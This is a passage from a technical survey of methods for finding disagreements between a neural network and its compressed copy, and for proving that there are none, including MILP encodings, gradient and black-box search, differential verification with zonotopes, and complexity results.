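Top-1 equivalence also has looser and stricter versions with confusingly similar names. Kleine Büning and colleagues define top-k equivalence as f's answer always being among g's k highest-scoring classes, which gets easier to satisfy as k grows. Eleftheriadis and colleagues require the k highest classes to be the same and in the same order, so a larger k makes their definition stricter. The two definitions are the same when k = 1 if there are no ties.

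### Two networks with one input

Exact search for a disagreement uses the mixed-integer encoding of a single network twice. MILPEquiv, the program of Kleine Büning and colleagues, does it as follows:

1. Create one variable per pixel. Both networks read these same variables.
2. Encode f on these pixels, with its own variables for its hidden units and scores. Encode g on them in the same way.
3. Create a variable for each class that must be 0 or 1, let exactly one of them be 1, and require that class to have f's highest score. Call it c.
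4. Require some other class to have a higher score than c in g. The models now give different answers.
5. Minimise the distance d from x0, encoded as for a single network.

The two models must share their input pixels, because otherwise the solver could give f a picture of a 4 and g a picture of a 9.

Step 5 minimises the distance from x0 to a disagreement. Kleine Büning and colleagues explain why maximising the radius within which the models agree doesn't work. A solver looks for values that satisfy the constraints, and x = x0 satisfies "the models agree at x, and x is within d of x0" for any d. The solver could therefore increase d without limit.

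Some solvers can only determine whether a solution exists. For these, d is a radius that stays fixed during each run, and the binary search from the first section shrinks it between runs. A solver can also maximise the gap between g's best score and its score for c within a fixed radius. If the maximum is above zero, the solution is the strongest disagreement within that radius, which is usually not the nearest.

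In the combined problem, the solver has to decide whether each unstable unit in both networks is on or off. If each network has 30 unstable units, there are 2⁶⁰ patterns, compared with 2³⁰ for one network, although many of them may be impossible. The encoding connects the networks only through the input pixels they share, even when one network is a lightly pruned copy of the other.

#### Ties

Suppose f gives "4" and "9" the same top score, exactly 6.0, and g scores "9" clearly highest. Step 3 allows the solver to choose "4" as f's answer and report a disagreement, but the software that runs f might output "9", in which case the models agree. Kleine Büning and colleagues therefore require f's best class to lead by a small threshold. They use a second threshold in step 4 because a mixed-integer program allows "at least" but not "strictly more than".

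Both thresholds weaken the result slightly. The solver ignores inputs on which f's lead is below the threshold, and the disagreement it returns may be slightly farther away than the true nearest one. Kleine Büning and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum they compute doesn't guarantee that the models agree at every smaller distance. They suggest a separate check with a slightly smaller fixed radius.

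Eleftheriadis and colleagues instead break ties as software normally does, in favor of the class listed first. Class i wins if its score is strictly higher than the score of every earlier class and at least as high as the score of every later class. They use Z3, a general-purpose solver that accepts strict inequalities, so they don't need a threshold. With ten classes, requiring the two models to disagree means requiring one of 90 possible pairs of different winners.

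### Removing the unit from the one-input example

The network from the section on exact solvers, here called f, has the margin 0.8 − x − 5.5·ReLU(−x − 0.1). Removing its only hidden unit gives a second model, g, with the margin 0.8 − x. Each model chooses class A when its margin is positive and class B when it is negative.

Suppose all the data lie between −0.1 and 0.7. The unit is off at every data point, so f and g produce identical outputs on all the data. Someone pruning the network would have every reason to remove this unit. But the models are not the same:

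| Input | Answer of f | Answer of g |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.3 | B | A |
| Between −0.3 and 0.8 | A | A |
| Above 0.8 | B | B |

An exact search from x0 = 0 again covers both states of the unit. If the unit is off, the margins are equal, so f and g can't disagree. If it is on, g's margin is at least 0.9, so g outputs A, while f changes to B below −0.3 as before. The nearest disagreement is therefore 0.3 away. This matches the rule from the first section, because the minimum distortion is 0.3 for f and 0.8 for g.

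At −0.3, f has a tie. If A comes first in the list of classes, f still outputs A there, and the models disagree only once x is below −0.3. If B comes first, −0.3 is the nearest disagreement. With a threshold of 0.001 on f's margin, the solver returns about −0.3002 in either case.

If the data point is at 0.7 instead, both models change from A to B at 0.8, only 0.1 away. The nearest disagreement is still at −0.3, which is now 1.0 away. Both models misclassify an adversarial example just beyond 0.8, so it doesn't show whether pruning changed the network. Measuring each model's minimum distortion separately would give 0.1 for both and miss the difference between them.

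### Anywhere, near one data point or near any

Three searches are easy to confuse here:

- **Is there a disagreement anywhere in the domain?** If x may be any number, then −100 is a valid answer. It is a real disagreement, but it is nowhere near the data.
- **Which disagreement is nearest to x0?** For x0 = 0, it is at −0.3, a distance of 0.3.
- **Which disagreement is nearest to any data point?** If one of the data points is at −0.1, the smallest distance is 0.2.

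To find the disagreement nearest to any data point, a solver can check the data points one at a time, using the smallest distance found so far as the limit. Once it has found a disagreement at a distance of 0.2 from one data point, it only needs to rule out disagreements within 0.2 of each of the others. If it finds a closer one, the limit shrinks. For the MNIST training set, this still means up to 60,000 proofs. The alternative is to solve a single large problem with an extra 0-or-1 variable for each data point, in which the solver also chooses which data point to use.

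Kleine Büning and colleagues reduced the number of searches by grouping similar training images into clusters and starting from the centres of the five densest, which each contained 66 to 91 images. A centre is typical of its cluster but needn't be a training image, so the distance from a centre may not be the distance from any training image.

#### Disagreements with pruned and student networks

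The original network classified digits of 8 × 8 pixels and had hidden layers of 32 and 16 ReLU units. It was pruned in steps of 10%, with retraining after each step, and several smaller student networks were also trained. MILPEquiv then searched for the smallest L1 distance from each cluster centre at which a compressed network disagreed with the original. The searches took between 1 and 30 minutes on a laptop processor.

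The distance stayed roughly level until half of the weights were gone. With 60% or 70% gone, it fell for two of the clusters but stayed level or rose for the other three. With 80% or 90% gone, it fell. Kleine Büning and colleagues suspect that the moderately overpruned networks had kept what was needed for the easy clusters at the expense of the hard ones. The student's structure also affected the distance. A student with three layers of 12 units disagreed with the original much nearer to some centres than a student with a single layer of 36.

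When the solver could use any valid image, it found a disagreement within a minute for every pair of networks. One image was a meaningless pattern that the original network classed as a 5 and a pruned copy classed as a 6. The results were more useful close to a cluster centre. One image within an L1 distance of 13.6 from the centre still looked like a 0 to the researchers. The original network classed it as a 0, but a copy with only 20% of the weights pruned classed it as a 6. Pixel values run from 0 to 16, so the total change was less than turning a single pixel from black to white.

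On another image, found by a search with twice that radius, the original network was the one that got the digit wrong. A person has to look at the image to tell which model is wrong. *Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes this as one of the main problems with testing models against each other.

### Gradient search for disagreements

*DeepXplore* made gradient search for disagreements popular. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, start from an input that all the models assign to the same class c, so they don't need to know its correct label. They pick one model at random to push away from c, while the others should keep c. With two models, where f is the one to change, the search raises

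p_g(x) − λ·p_f(x),

where p_f and p_g are the probabilities that the models give to class c. The positive number λ sets how much lowering f's probability matters compared with keeping g's high. Each step moves the input along the gradient of this expression and then checks whether the models give different answers.

The full method also has a term for *neuron coverage*, which is the share of hidden units that at least one test input has switched on. At each step, the method picks a unit that no test input has switched on yet and tries to raise its output. Pei and colleagues wanted varied disagreements because many similar ones might have the same cause.

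DeepXplore tested 15 networks, three for each of five datasets: digits, photographs, driving video, PDF files and Android apps. On a laptop, it found a disagreement in less than a second on average. One driving network correctly turned left on a road scene, but turned right into the guardrail when the search made the picture slightly darker. Retraining on the disagreements improved accuracy by up to 3%.

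But DeepXplore doesn't look for the *nearest* disagreement. Its objective has no term for the distance from x0, and it stops at the first disagreement it finds. To keep the correct label unchanged, it limits the kind of change rather than its size. For example, it may brighten or darken every pixel by the same amount, or add small black rectangles that look like dirt on the lens. If the models agree on every input it tries, the search continues, because the published algorithm leaves its inner loop only when the models disagree.

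#### A zero gradient where the data are

In the one-input example, the two models give the same probability p to class A everywhere to the right of −0.1. DeepXplore's objective there is (1 − λ)·p, and the result depends on λ:

- With λ = 1, the objective is zero at every such input and so is its gradient. The search doesn't move.
- With λ above 1, the search lowers p by moving right. It passes 0.8, where both models change to B, and never finds a disagreement.
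- With λ below 1, it raises p by moving left. It crosses −0.1, where the unit switches on and f's probability begins to fall, and continues to a disagreement beyond −0.3.

So the search can succeed, but only because raising the shared probability happens to lead in the right direction. Success also depends on which model's answer the search is set to change. If it is set to change g's answer while keeping f's, then with λ below 1 and small steps it stops near −0.1, because going further left lowers the probability it is meant to keep high.

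The coverage term is meant for hidden units like this one, which no data point switches on. But when a ReLU unit is off, its output is zero and stays zero after a small change to the input, so its gradient is also zero and can't guide the search.

In practice, a pruned network rarely matches the original exactly on the data, so the gradient of the difference between their outputs usually isn't zero. It may still be of little use for finding a disagreement if the parts of the network that differ are mostly inactive near the data. Random starting points help, as they do in ordinary adversarial attacks.

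One way to look for a nearby disagreement with gradient search is to run a minimum-distance attack, such as FAB, on each model and test the resulting examples on the other. An example that fools only one model is a disagreement, and the nearest disagreement is at most as far from the input as that example. If f and g change their outputs at the same point, as they do at 0.8, this method finds no disagreement there, and the search needs an objective that involves both models.

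#### Searching without gradients

The gradient may not be available for compressed models. Tian and colleagues point out that the software that runs these models on phones usually returns only the final output. A network with whole-number weights has no gradient in the ordinary sense, and PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, gives an error if someone requests a gradient for whole-number values.

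Searches on these models therefore alter the input and look only at the outputs. *DiverGet* (2022) credits TensorFuzz (2018) as the first to look for disagreements between a network and its quantised copy. TensorFuzz makes random changes and keeps the inputs that put the network into new states. DiffChaser, a later tool, breeds a pool of altered images and favours those where a model's top class has only a small lead over the second. These images are near a decision boundary, but the boundary may be the same in both models. In the one-input example, DiffChaser would favour inputs near 0.8, where f and g always agree.

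DFLARE, a tool by Tian and colleagues, gives an altered image a higher score when the two models' outputs differ more, and also when those outputs haven't appeared before. It makes one change at a time and favours the kinds of change that have tended to raise the score. On average it took 0.52 seconds and 25 queries to find a disagreement, compared with 52 seconds and about 3,640 queries for DiffChaser. On ImageNet, DiffChaser found a disagreement from only about 20% of the starting images. DFLARE stops at the first disagreement it finds, so its speed doesn't show how near that disagreement is to the starting image.

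Tian and colleagues used the disagreements to train a small extra layer that corrects the compressed model's output, which removed up to 48% of them. Many disagreements are enough for this training, and they don't need to be the nearest ones.

### Forests of decision trees

Gradient search doesn't work on decision trees. A tree tests one feature at a time, such as whether s is at most 5, and returns the class at the end of the path. A *random forest* combines the votes of many trees. The output of either stays constant until some feature crosses a threshold, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

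Exact search works on forests much as it does on networks. Z3 can represent each tree as nested if-then-else rules, and the forest's answer as a count of the trees' votes. To compare a forest with a pruned copy, one writes both in terms of the same features and requires their answers to differ. If Z3 finds no solution, the two forests give the same answer for every allowed input. Specialised tools such as *Forest GUMP* by Murtovi, Bainczyk and colleagues (2023) can also check whether random forests are equivalent.

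A small forest shows what the solver returns. There are two features, s and t, each between 0 and 10, and three trees:

- Tree 1 votes A if s ≤ 5, otherwise B.
- Tree 2 votes A if t ≤ 5, otherwise B.
- Tree 3 votes A if s ≤ 8, otherwise B.

The pruned copy keeps only tree 1. If s is at most 5, trees 1 and 3 both vote A, so the forest and its copy agree. If s is above 8, both trees vote B, and the models agree again. In between, tree 1 votes B and tree 3 votes A, so the forest's prediction depends on tree 2. The forest predicts A when t is at most 5, while the copy predicts B. The disagreements therefore fill the rectangle with s above 5 and up to 8, and t from 0 to 5.

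Let the data point be s = 3, t = 2, where both models output A. If we query Z3 only for a disagreement, it may return any point in the rectangle, such as s = 8, t = 0, which is 7 away from the data point in L1. The nearest disagreements are just past s = 5, at a distance just over 2. To find them, we have to include the distance in the problem, either by having Z3 minimise |s − 3| + |t − 2| or by repeating the check with a smaller and smaller limit on that distance. If s can only be a whole number, the nearest disagreement is at s = 6, t = 2, exactly 3 away.

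Eleftheriadis and colleagues use the solver Z3 to check whether two neural networks differ anywhere in the allowed range of inputs. If they do, the method returns a disagreement, but not necessarily the nearest one.

### Finding a disagreement and proving that there is none

*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) presents NNEquiv, a tool that takes a different approach to exact comparison. NNEquiv passes the set of all inputs in the region through f, unit by unit, and splits the set in two whenever a unit is on for some inputs and off for others. It then passes the inputs in each part through g in the same way. Both networks are linear on each final part, so a linear program can check whether they differ there.

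In the one-input example, f splits the range from −0.5 to 0.5 at −0.1. g does not split it, so NNEquiv compares two parts and finds the disagreement in the left one. For larger networks, the number of parts can grow exponentially, so NNEquiv relaxes some units first and splits them only if the result is inconclusive. This and other improvements cut the time for nine test problems from 54,390 seconds to 1,553.

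Those nine problems all required proving equivalence within a region, and neither tool was better on all of them. NNEquiv did better on the four that used collision-avoidance networks with only five inputs, and MILPEquiv timed out after three hours on three of those. The other five were digit problems with 64 inputs, and MILPEquiv was faster on four of them.

NNEquiv did much better at finding counterexamples. Teuber and colleagues gave each tool two minutes on each of 900 regions known to contain a violation of the equivalence being tested.

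| | Counterexamples found | Total time | Time per counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNEquiv | 890 of 900 | 3,597 s | 2.7 s |
| MILPEquiv | 305 of 900 | 75,989 s | 14.9 s |
| MILPEquiv, without computing tight bounds first | 315 of 900 | 72,515 s | 7.2 s |

They attribute the gap to the time MILPEquiv needs to find any values that satisfy the encoding of both networks. NNEquiv doesn't need this search because every part it produces consists of real inputs and their real outputs.

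However, the test gives little evidence about finding the *nearest* disagreement. Teuber and colleagues found the 900 violations by random sampling and centred each region on one of them, so running the two networks once on the centre would have produced a counterexample every time, at distance zero. A harder test would start from data points on which the models agree, where the disagreements may fill only a small part of the region. NNEquiv also checks a fixed region, so finding the nearest disagreement with it would take a binary search over the radius.

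Every search for the nearest disagreement ends with a proof that the two models agree on all closer inputs, and proofs of agreement take the most computation. Eleftheriadis and colleagues gave the solver Z3 ten minutes for each comparison. In four of five pairs of differently built MNIST networks, Z3 found images that the two networks classified differently, taking 17 to 118 seconds. It ran out of memory on the fifth pair. Z3 also proved networks equivalent to exact duplicates, even one with 5.6 million weights, though this took up to 26 minutes in a test without the time limit.

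They then tried the case in between, which is closest to what people want to check after a small change. They altered one of the 7,960 weights in an MNIST network at random. Z3 proved in 30 seconds that the outputs stayed within a wide tolerance, but it could not determine whether the networks were Top-1 equivalent. After they altered a second weight, it could not resolve any of the comparisons within the ten-minute limit. The encoding represents the two networks separately and does not use the fact that 7,958 of their weights are the same.

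## Why does tracking the difference between two models help to prove that they agree?

Suppose we know only that two models each give the class "4" a score between 0 and 10. We can then narrow the difference between the scores only to the range from −10 to 10, even if the models are identical, because the separate ranges leave out the fact that both scores come from the same image. MILPEquiv encodes both networks on shared pixels, which keeps this link between the scores at first, but each relaxed ReLU unit weakens it.

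*Differential verification* goes through both networks together, pairs each unit in one with its counterpart in the other, and directly bounds the difference between their values. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) gives the example of two models with a single weight each, 2.1x and 2x, where x lies between −1 and 1. Calculating each model's range separately and subtracting one from the other gives a difference between −4.1 and 4.1, but the actual difference is 0.1x, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

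The ReluDiff paper also tested existing verifiers on a simple problem: proving that a network gives the same output as itself. For this test, two copies of a network were merged into one that computes the difference between their outputs. ReluVal, a verifier that splits the input region into smaller pieces, timed out after several hours. DeepPoly is incomplete and can't find the proof however long it runs. ReluDiff needed less than a second.

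### From one layer to the next

Take one term in a unit's weighted sum, with weight w_f and incoming value a_f in model f, and w_g and a_g in model g. Adding and subtracting w_f·a_g gives

w_f·a_f − w_g·a_g = w_f·(a_f − a_g) + (w_f − w_g)·a_g.

The new difference is therefore the old difference times f's weight, plus the weight difference times g's incoming value. If the weights are similar and the old difference is small, the new difference is small too, even when the values are large.

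The example network in *ReluDiff* has two inputs, x₁ between 4 and 6 and x₂ between 1 and 5. Model g is a copy of f with every weight rounded to a whole number. Before the ReLU, the two units in the first layer have these values:

| | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| f | 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂, from −2.9 to 9.3 | 1.1x₁ + x₂, from 5.4 to 11.6 |
| g | 2x₁ − 2x₂, from −2 to 10 | x₁ + x₂, from 5 to 11 |
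| f − g | −0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂, from −1.1 to −0.5 | 0.1x₁, from 0.4 to 0.6 |

Subtracting the separate ranges would only have placed the first unit's difference between −12.9 and 11.3.

#### Two ReLUs at a time

Each unit in a pair can be on, off or unstable in the region, which makes nine combinations. Most of them are easy:

- If both units are off, the difference is zero.
- If both are on, the difference stays as it was.
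- If only one is on and the other is off, the difference is the value of the unit that is on, with a minus sign if it belongs to g.
- If one is off and the other is unstable, the difference is the output of the unstable unit, again with a minus sign if it belongs to g.

In the remaining three combinations, at least one unit is unstable and neither is always off. The difference after the ReLU is then a nonlinear function of the input, so the verifier has to relax it. But a ReLU never moves two numbers farther apart or reverses their order. In the example, the first unit is unstable in both models, and f's value is 0.5 to 1.1 below g's, so the difference after the ReLU lies between −1.1 and 0. The second unit is on in both models, so its difference is still 0.4 to 0.6.

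Tracking the difference helps most when the verifier relaxes a unit. The error from relaxing a unit in a single network depends on how widely the unit's value can vary, here over a range of about 12, while the error from relaxing the difference between two units depends on how far apart their values are. If the second network is an identical copy of the first, the difference is zero in every layer, so one pass through the networks completes the proof.

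Now say a unit in the next layer has weights 0.9 and 1.2 in f, both of which g rounds to 1. The formula gives:

| | From the first unit | From the second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Old difference × f's weight | 0.9 × (−1.1 to 0) = −0.99 to 0 | 1.2 × (0.4 to 0.6) = 0.48 to 0.72 |
| Weight difference × g's value | −0.1 × (0 to 10) = −1 to 0 | 0.2 × (5 to 11) = 1 to 2.2 |

Adding everything up gives a new difference between −0.51 and 2.92. Separate ranges for the two models would give −14.52 to 17.29, about nine times as wide. For the output of their whole example network, Paulsen and colleagues report a difference between −0.53 and 6.81, compared with −25.76 to 22.93 from separate ranges.

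The pairing requires both networks to have the same number of layers. If pruning has removed whole units, the verifier can replace them with zero-weight units.

### ReluDiff and NeuroDiff

If the bound on the difference is too loose for a proof, ReluDiff tests some sample inputs to see whether any breaks the property. If none does, it halves the range of one input and repeats the calculation on each half. To choose which input to halve, it multiplies the width of each input's range by the gradient of the *difference* between the models. In one of the paper's examples, x₁ has more influence on the output of f, so ReluVal would split x₁. ReluDiff splits x₂ instead, because the two networks differ mainly in how they treat x₂.

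Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 842 problems that required proving that two networks' outputs stay within τ of each other. In each, the second network was a copy of the first with its weights reduced from 32 bits to 16. ReluDiff proved 745 of them, while neither ReluVal nor DeepPoly proved more than 413. On one property of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, ReluVal examined more than 66 million pieces of the input region and ReluDiff about 66,000. The copies were very close to the originals, however, which is the best case for the method. Even so, on an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 units, ReluDiff proved only 22 of 100 problems in which every pixel could change by 3 of the 255 grey levels.

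One weakness is that ReluDiff replaces the difference between two unstable units with a plain range of numbers, such as −1.1 to 0. The range no longer shows which inputs produce which difference, so errors in later layers can't cancel. The same group's next tool, *NeuroDiff* (2020), uses tighter convex approximations of the differences.

### VeryDiff and zonotopes

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber and colleagues, 2025) presents VeryDiff, a tool that represents the differences as zonotopes. A *zonotope* describes each quantity as a centre plus a weighted sum of terms e₁, e₂ and so on, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. Quantities can share terms, which records how they vary together. With two quantities, the possible pairs of values form a polygon that is symmetric about its centre, such as a parallelogram or a hexagon.

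In the rounding example, x₁ = 5 + e₁ and x₂ = 3 + 2e₂. Before the ReLU, the first unit is then

- 3.2 + 1.9e₁ − 4.2e₂ in f,
- 4 + 2e₁ − 4e₂ in g, and
- −0.8 − 0.1e₁ − 0.2e₂ for the difference.

The sizes of the weights on the e's give the range, which for the difference is −0.8 ± 0.3, or −1.1 to −0.5 as before. Zonotopes represent weighted sums exactly, so up to this point subtracting g's zonotope from f's would have worked just as well.

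The ReLU changes this because a zonotope can't follow the bend in the function. The verifier uses a straight line instead and adds a new term for the error. For g's unit, the output becomes 0.83z + 0.83 + 0.83e₃, where z is the value before the ReLU. The same step for f adds the error term 1.11e₄. The verifier treats e₃ and e₄ as independent, so their errors add up when it subtracts one zonotope from the other. It finds that the difference lies between −2.91 and 1.67. This is much tighter than the −10 to 9.3 it would get by subtracting ranges, but VeryDiff's separate zonotope for the difference gives −1.1 to 0.

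VeryDiff therefore carries three zonotopes through the layers, one for each network and one for the difference. If the bound on the output difference isn't tight enough to prove that the networks agree, it splits the range of one input in half, as ReluDiff does.

### How many more proofs it gives

Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with other tools on pruned networks, asking each to prove that the original and pruned networks' outputs agreed to within τ or find a counterexample. The aircraft networks had lost 5% to 30% of their units, and τ was 0.05. The MNIST network, which had two layers of 100 units, had lost 5% of them, and τ was 1. The MNIST regions allowed either every pixel to change by 3 to 6 grey levels or 15 to 24 chosen pixels to change by any amount.

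| Tool | Aircraft, proofs | Aircraft, counterexamples | MNIST, proofs | MNIST, counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |

VeryDiff left open only three of the 306 aircraft problems, but 287 of the 701 MNIST problems. In a separate comparison on the slightly different property that NeuroDiff checks, VeryDiff proved 169 aircraft problems and 457 MNIST problems, while NeuroDiff proved 121 and 410.

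On MNIST, α,β-CROWN found nearly twice as many counterexamples as VeryDiff. Teuber and colleagues suspect that α,β-CROWN's adversarial attacks account for this. VeryDiff only tries the centre of each region and the inputs at which its zonotopes predict the worst violation. An attack is therefore a better starting point for *finding* a disagreement. In the comparison of proofs, α,β-CROWN was at a disadvantage because it ran on a single processor thread instead of a GPU.

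For a better test of difference tracking, Teuber and colleagues switched it off, left the rest of VeryDiff unchanged, and subtracted the two networks' zonotopes at the end. The number of proofs fell from 352 to 23 on the MNIST problems, and from 484 to 106 on networks that had been trained further after pruning. But on the aircraft networks it fell only from 150 to 149, and tracking made the typical proof slightly slower. Those networks have five inputs, so splitting the input ranges probably makes the pieces small enough for even loose bounds to work. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so halving the range of one pixel hardly reduces the region.

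#### Splitting without a guarantee

VeryDiff is not guaranteed to be complete, because it splits only the input ranges and never fixes a unit as on or off. In the one-input example, the hidden unit switches at −0.1. Repeatedly halving the range from −0.5 to 0.5 never puts a cut exactly at −0.1, so the unit stays unstable in one of the pieces. The relaxation error shrinks with that piece, which is enough if the property holds with some margin. If two models share a decision boundary inside the piece, there is no margin, and the splitting may never end. Splitting on the unit itself, as branch and bound does, would resolve this case in one step.

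VeryDiff proved more than the complete tools did within the time limit, so its lack of a completeness guarantee made little difference in these tests. The guarantee does matter in a binary search for the nearest disagreement, because an "unknown" result gives the search no proof with which to raise the lower bound.

### Why it doesn't help with Top-1 equivalence

For classifiers, we usually want to know whether two models choose the same class (Top-1 equivalence), and difference tracking did not help VeryDiff prove this. On the pruned MNIST networks, VeryDiff proved equivalence in 885 cases with tracking and 895 without. On the retrained networks, it proved equivalence in 1,401 cases with tracking and 1,433 without. Tracking takes extra time that VeryDiff could have used for more splits.

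Suppose the verifier has shown that g's margin for "4" over "9" is never more than 0.3 below f's. To prove Top-1 equivalence, it must show that g scores "4" above "9" wherever f does. But f's margin can be barely above zero, and there the bound allows g's margin to be as low as −0.3. Tightening the bound to 0.01 doesn't help, because f's margin can be smaller than that too. Teuber and colleagues point out that the same problem affects any method of bounding the difference.

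The exception is a bound that rules out any fall in the margin. In the one-input example, f and g have equal margins wherever the hidden unit is off. This zero difference proves that the models agree from 0.4 to 1.0, on both sides of their shared boundary at 0.8. A pruned and retrained network is unlikely to match the original so exactly.

If the region contains no decision boundary of f, a small enough difference also proves that the models agree, because f's margin then has a positive minimum. But an ordinary verifier could then prove separately that each model keeps its class. Difference tracking would be most valuable for disagreements beyond a boundary that both models share, but f's margin passes through zero in regions that include such a boundary.

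### Asking only about confident answers

Teuber and colleagues avoid this problem by checking a different property. They call g *δ-Top-1 equivalent* to f on a region if g chooses the same class as f wherever f gives that class a softmax probability of at least δ. Model f is the reference, usually the original network, and δ is at least 0.5.

Softmax makes the ratio between two classes' probabilities equal to e raised to the difference between their scores. If the top class has probability δ or more, every other class has at most 1 − δ, so the top class must lead each of them by at least

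ln(δ / (1 − δ)).

With δ = 0.9, the lead is at least ln 9, or about 2.2. If g's margin is never more than 0.3 below f's, then g's margin is at least 1.9 wherever f is 90% confident, so g must choose the same class. This bound on the difference is enough for a proof here, although it was useless for ordinary Top-1 equivalence. The minimum lead is 4.6 with δ = 0.99 and zero with δ = 0.5, where the problem is ordinary Top-1 equivalence again.

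The condition on the lead is exact for two classes but slightly too broad for more. With five classes, a lead of ln 9 over each of the others guarantees a probability of only 9/13, or about 69%. VeryDiff therefore also checks some inputs on which f is less than 90% confident. Its proofs remain valid, but a counterexample it finds may be one of these inputs and so not count.

#### Particle physics

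Teuber and colleagues tested this on small networks that sort particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider into five classes. Pruning is attractive here because such networks would have to keep up with the collider's data stream. They trained four networks, pruned 10% to 50% of the units and retrained them, producing 40 pruned networks. The regions were boxes extending up to three standard deviations from the mean of every input, rather than small neighbourhoods of data points. Using several values of δ gave 1,600 problems.

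VeryDiff found an input on which f was confident and g disagreed in 1,427 of the problems. This is unsurprising, because the accuracy of 17 of the 40 pruned networks had fallen from about 75% to below 57%. VeryDiff proved equivalence in 77 of the other 173 problems, and α,β-CROWN did so in 18.

VeryDiff proved 73 cases even with difference tracking switched off, so most of this gap doesn't come from tracking. Turning tracking on gained seven proofs and lost three. The seven gained are more useful because their δ is between 0.9 and 0.9999, while the three lost have δ = 0.9999999 and so cover only inputs on which f is almost certain. Tracking also saved time on problems that both versions solved, by a factor of 677 for one proof at δ = 0.99.

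Tracking the difference helps more when the two networks are more similar. On networks that classify grains of rice from seven measurements, tracking gained 37 proofs and lost one when the second network was only pruned, and gained eight when the second network was also retrained. The speed-up was also smaller for networks with four hidden layers than for networks with two, probably because the relaxation errors build up from layer to layer.

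#### What the weaker property leaves out

A proof of δ-Top-1 equivalence doesn't rule out nearby disagreements, because it only covers inputs on which f's confidence is at least δ. In the one-input example with ε = 0.5, f is never more than 71% confident in the region, so f and g are 0.9-Top-1 equivalent there even though they disagree everywhere below −0.3. The nearest disagreement on which f is at least 90% confident is at about −0.79, outside the region.

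Whether this is acceptable depends on the purpose. Someone replacing a network may not mind if the new one differs on images that the old one was unsure about. But a search restricted to confident answers will miss the nearest disagreement if it lies just past f's decision boundary, where f is least confident. The property also assumes that f's confidence is meaningful. Teuber and colleagues accept this assumption because users already trust f.

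### Reusing the original network's proof

Another way to save work is to start from a proof about the original network. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) does this for pruned or quantised networks. Suppose a solver has proved that the original makes no error within ε of x0 by searching through many combinations of on and off units and finding a contradiction in each. MUC-G4 reduces each contradiction to a smallest set of unit states that still causes it. For example, if "unit 1 off, unit 2 off, unit 3 on" is impossible, "unit 1 off" may be impossible by itself.

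The solver first checks whether these small contradictions still hold for the compressed network. If one does, the solver can skip every combination that contains it, and it searches again only where a contradiction no longer holds. On aircraft networks with quantised weights, at least 95% of the contradictions still held in 94% of cases. Results varied much more on MNIST networks with 20% of their connections removed. At least 80% of the contradictions still held in about half of those cases, but fewer than 20% did in a sixth of the cases.

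Li and Li report average speed-ups of 14.1 times on the aircraft networks and 9.2 times on MNIST, measured against their own basic solver rather than a leading verifier such as α,β-CROWN. The MNIST test had only 32 problems, and three of them took much longer than with the basic solver.

MUC-G4 proves a property of each network separately, which doesn't generally show that the networks agree. It does show agreement if the property fixes the class, but such a proof can't extend past the nearest error of either network, so it can't show that they agree on both sides of a decision boundary they share.

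Quantised networks raise a further problem because they compute with rounded numbers, which adds to the difference. *QEBVerif* (2022), by Zhang, Song and Sun, is a tool for proving bounds on this quantisation error. Teuber and colleagues describe it as sound and complete but not directly applicable to other kinds of network. They left quantised networks out of their tests because neither VeryDiff nor the other available equivalence tools can guarantee that floating-point rounding errors don't affect a proof.

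## How large a model can complete search handle?

Whether a complete search finishes depends on much more than the size of the network. The largest network in the 2026 round of VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural-network verifiers, was VGG-16, a photograph classifier with 138 million parameters (its weights and added constants). The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved all 18 problems on it. But the same tool left 77 of 200 problems unsolved on two small vision transformers, image classifiers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each.

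### The worst case

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that finding an input in a given region for which a ReLU network breaks a given property is NP-complete. A problem is in *NP* if a proposed solution is quick to check. Finding an adversarial example within ε is in NP, because anyone can check a proposed example by running the network on it. A problem in NP is *NP-complete* if every other problem in NP can be quickly rewritten as a case of it. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP, and nobody has found one.

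The usual proof turns a logical formula into a network. The formula is a list of clauses such as "a, or not b, or c", and the problem is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). One ReLU unit is enough for this clause:

1 − ReLU(b − a − c).

This is 0 when a and c are false and b is true, which is the only way to break the clause, and 1 otherwise. Fractions have no logical meaning, so the network also has to exclude them. The expression a − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A second output can sum this expression over all the variables, and the property can require the sum to be zero. An input that meets both conditions exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network could quickly determine whether any formula has a solution.

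Even approximating the answer is hard. Weng and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a result within a factor of 0.99·ln(n) of the minimum L1 distortion, unless every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time. Here n is the number of units, so for 1,000 units the factor is about 6.8.

For two networks, Teuber and colleagues proved that finding a Top-1 disagreement in a region is also NP-complete. Proving that there is none is *coNP-complete*, the matching class for the opposite answer. Comparing two networks is at least as hard as checking one, because the second network may be the constant dummy model from the first section. Ties made the proof difficult, because a disagreement requires the second network to score some other class strictly higher, while the earlier hardness proofs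 used conditions that allow equality. Teuber and colleagues therefore first proved that the strict version of the one-network problem is NP-complete.

By these results, searching one network and searching two are in the same complexity class, but they can take different amounts of time. One network with 30 units can have up to 2³⁰ patterns, and two such networks can have up to 2⁶⁰. Both cases fall in the same class because both counts grow exponentially with the number of units.

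The results rule out a method that is fast and exact on *every* network, including ones built to encode a difficult formula. They don't show that any particular trained network is hard to search, which only experiments can determine. On the small trained networks discussed earlier, attacks came within about 13% of the minimum distortion on average, far better than Weng and colleagues' factor. Even networks that encode formulas can be easy to search. VNN-COMP includes 100 of them, with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses each, and Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved every one within a limit of about 100 seconds per problem.

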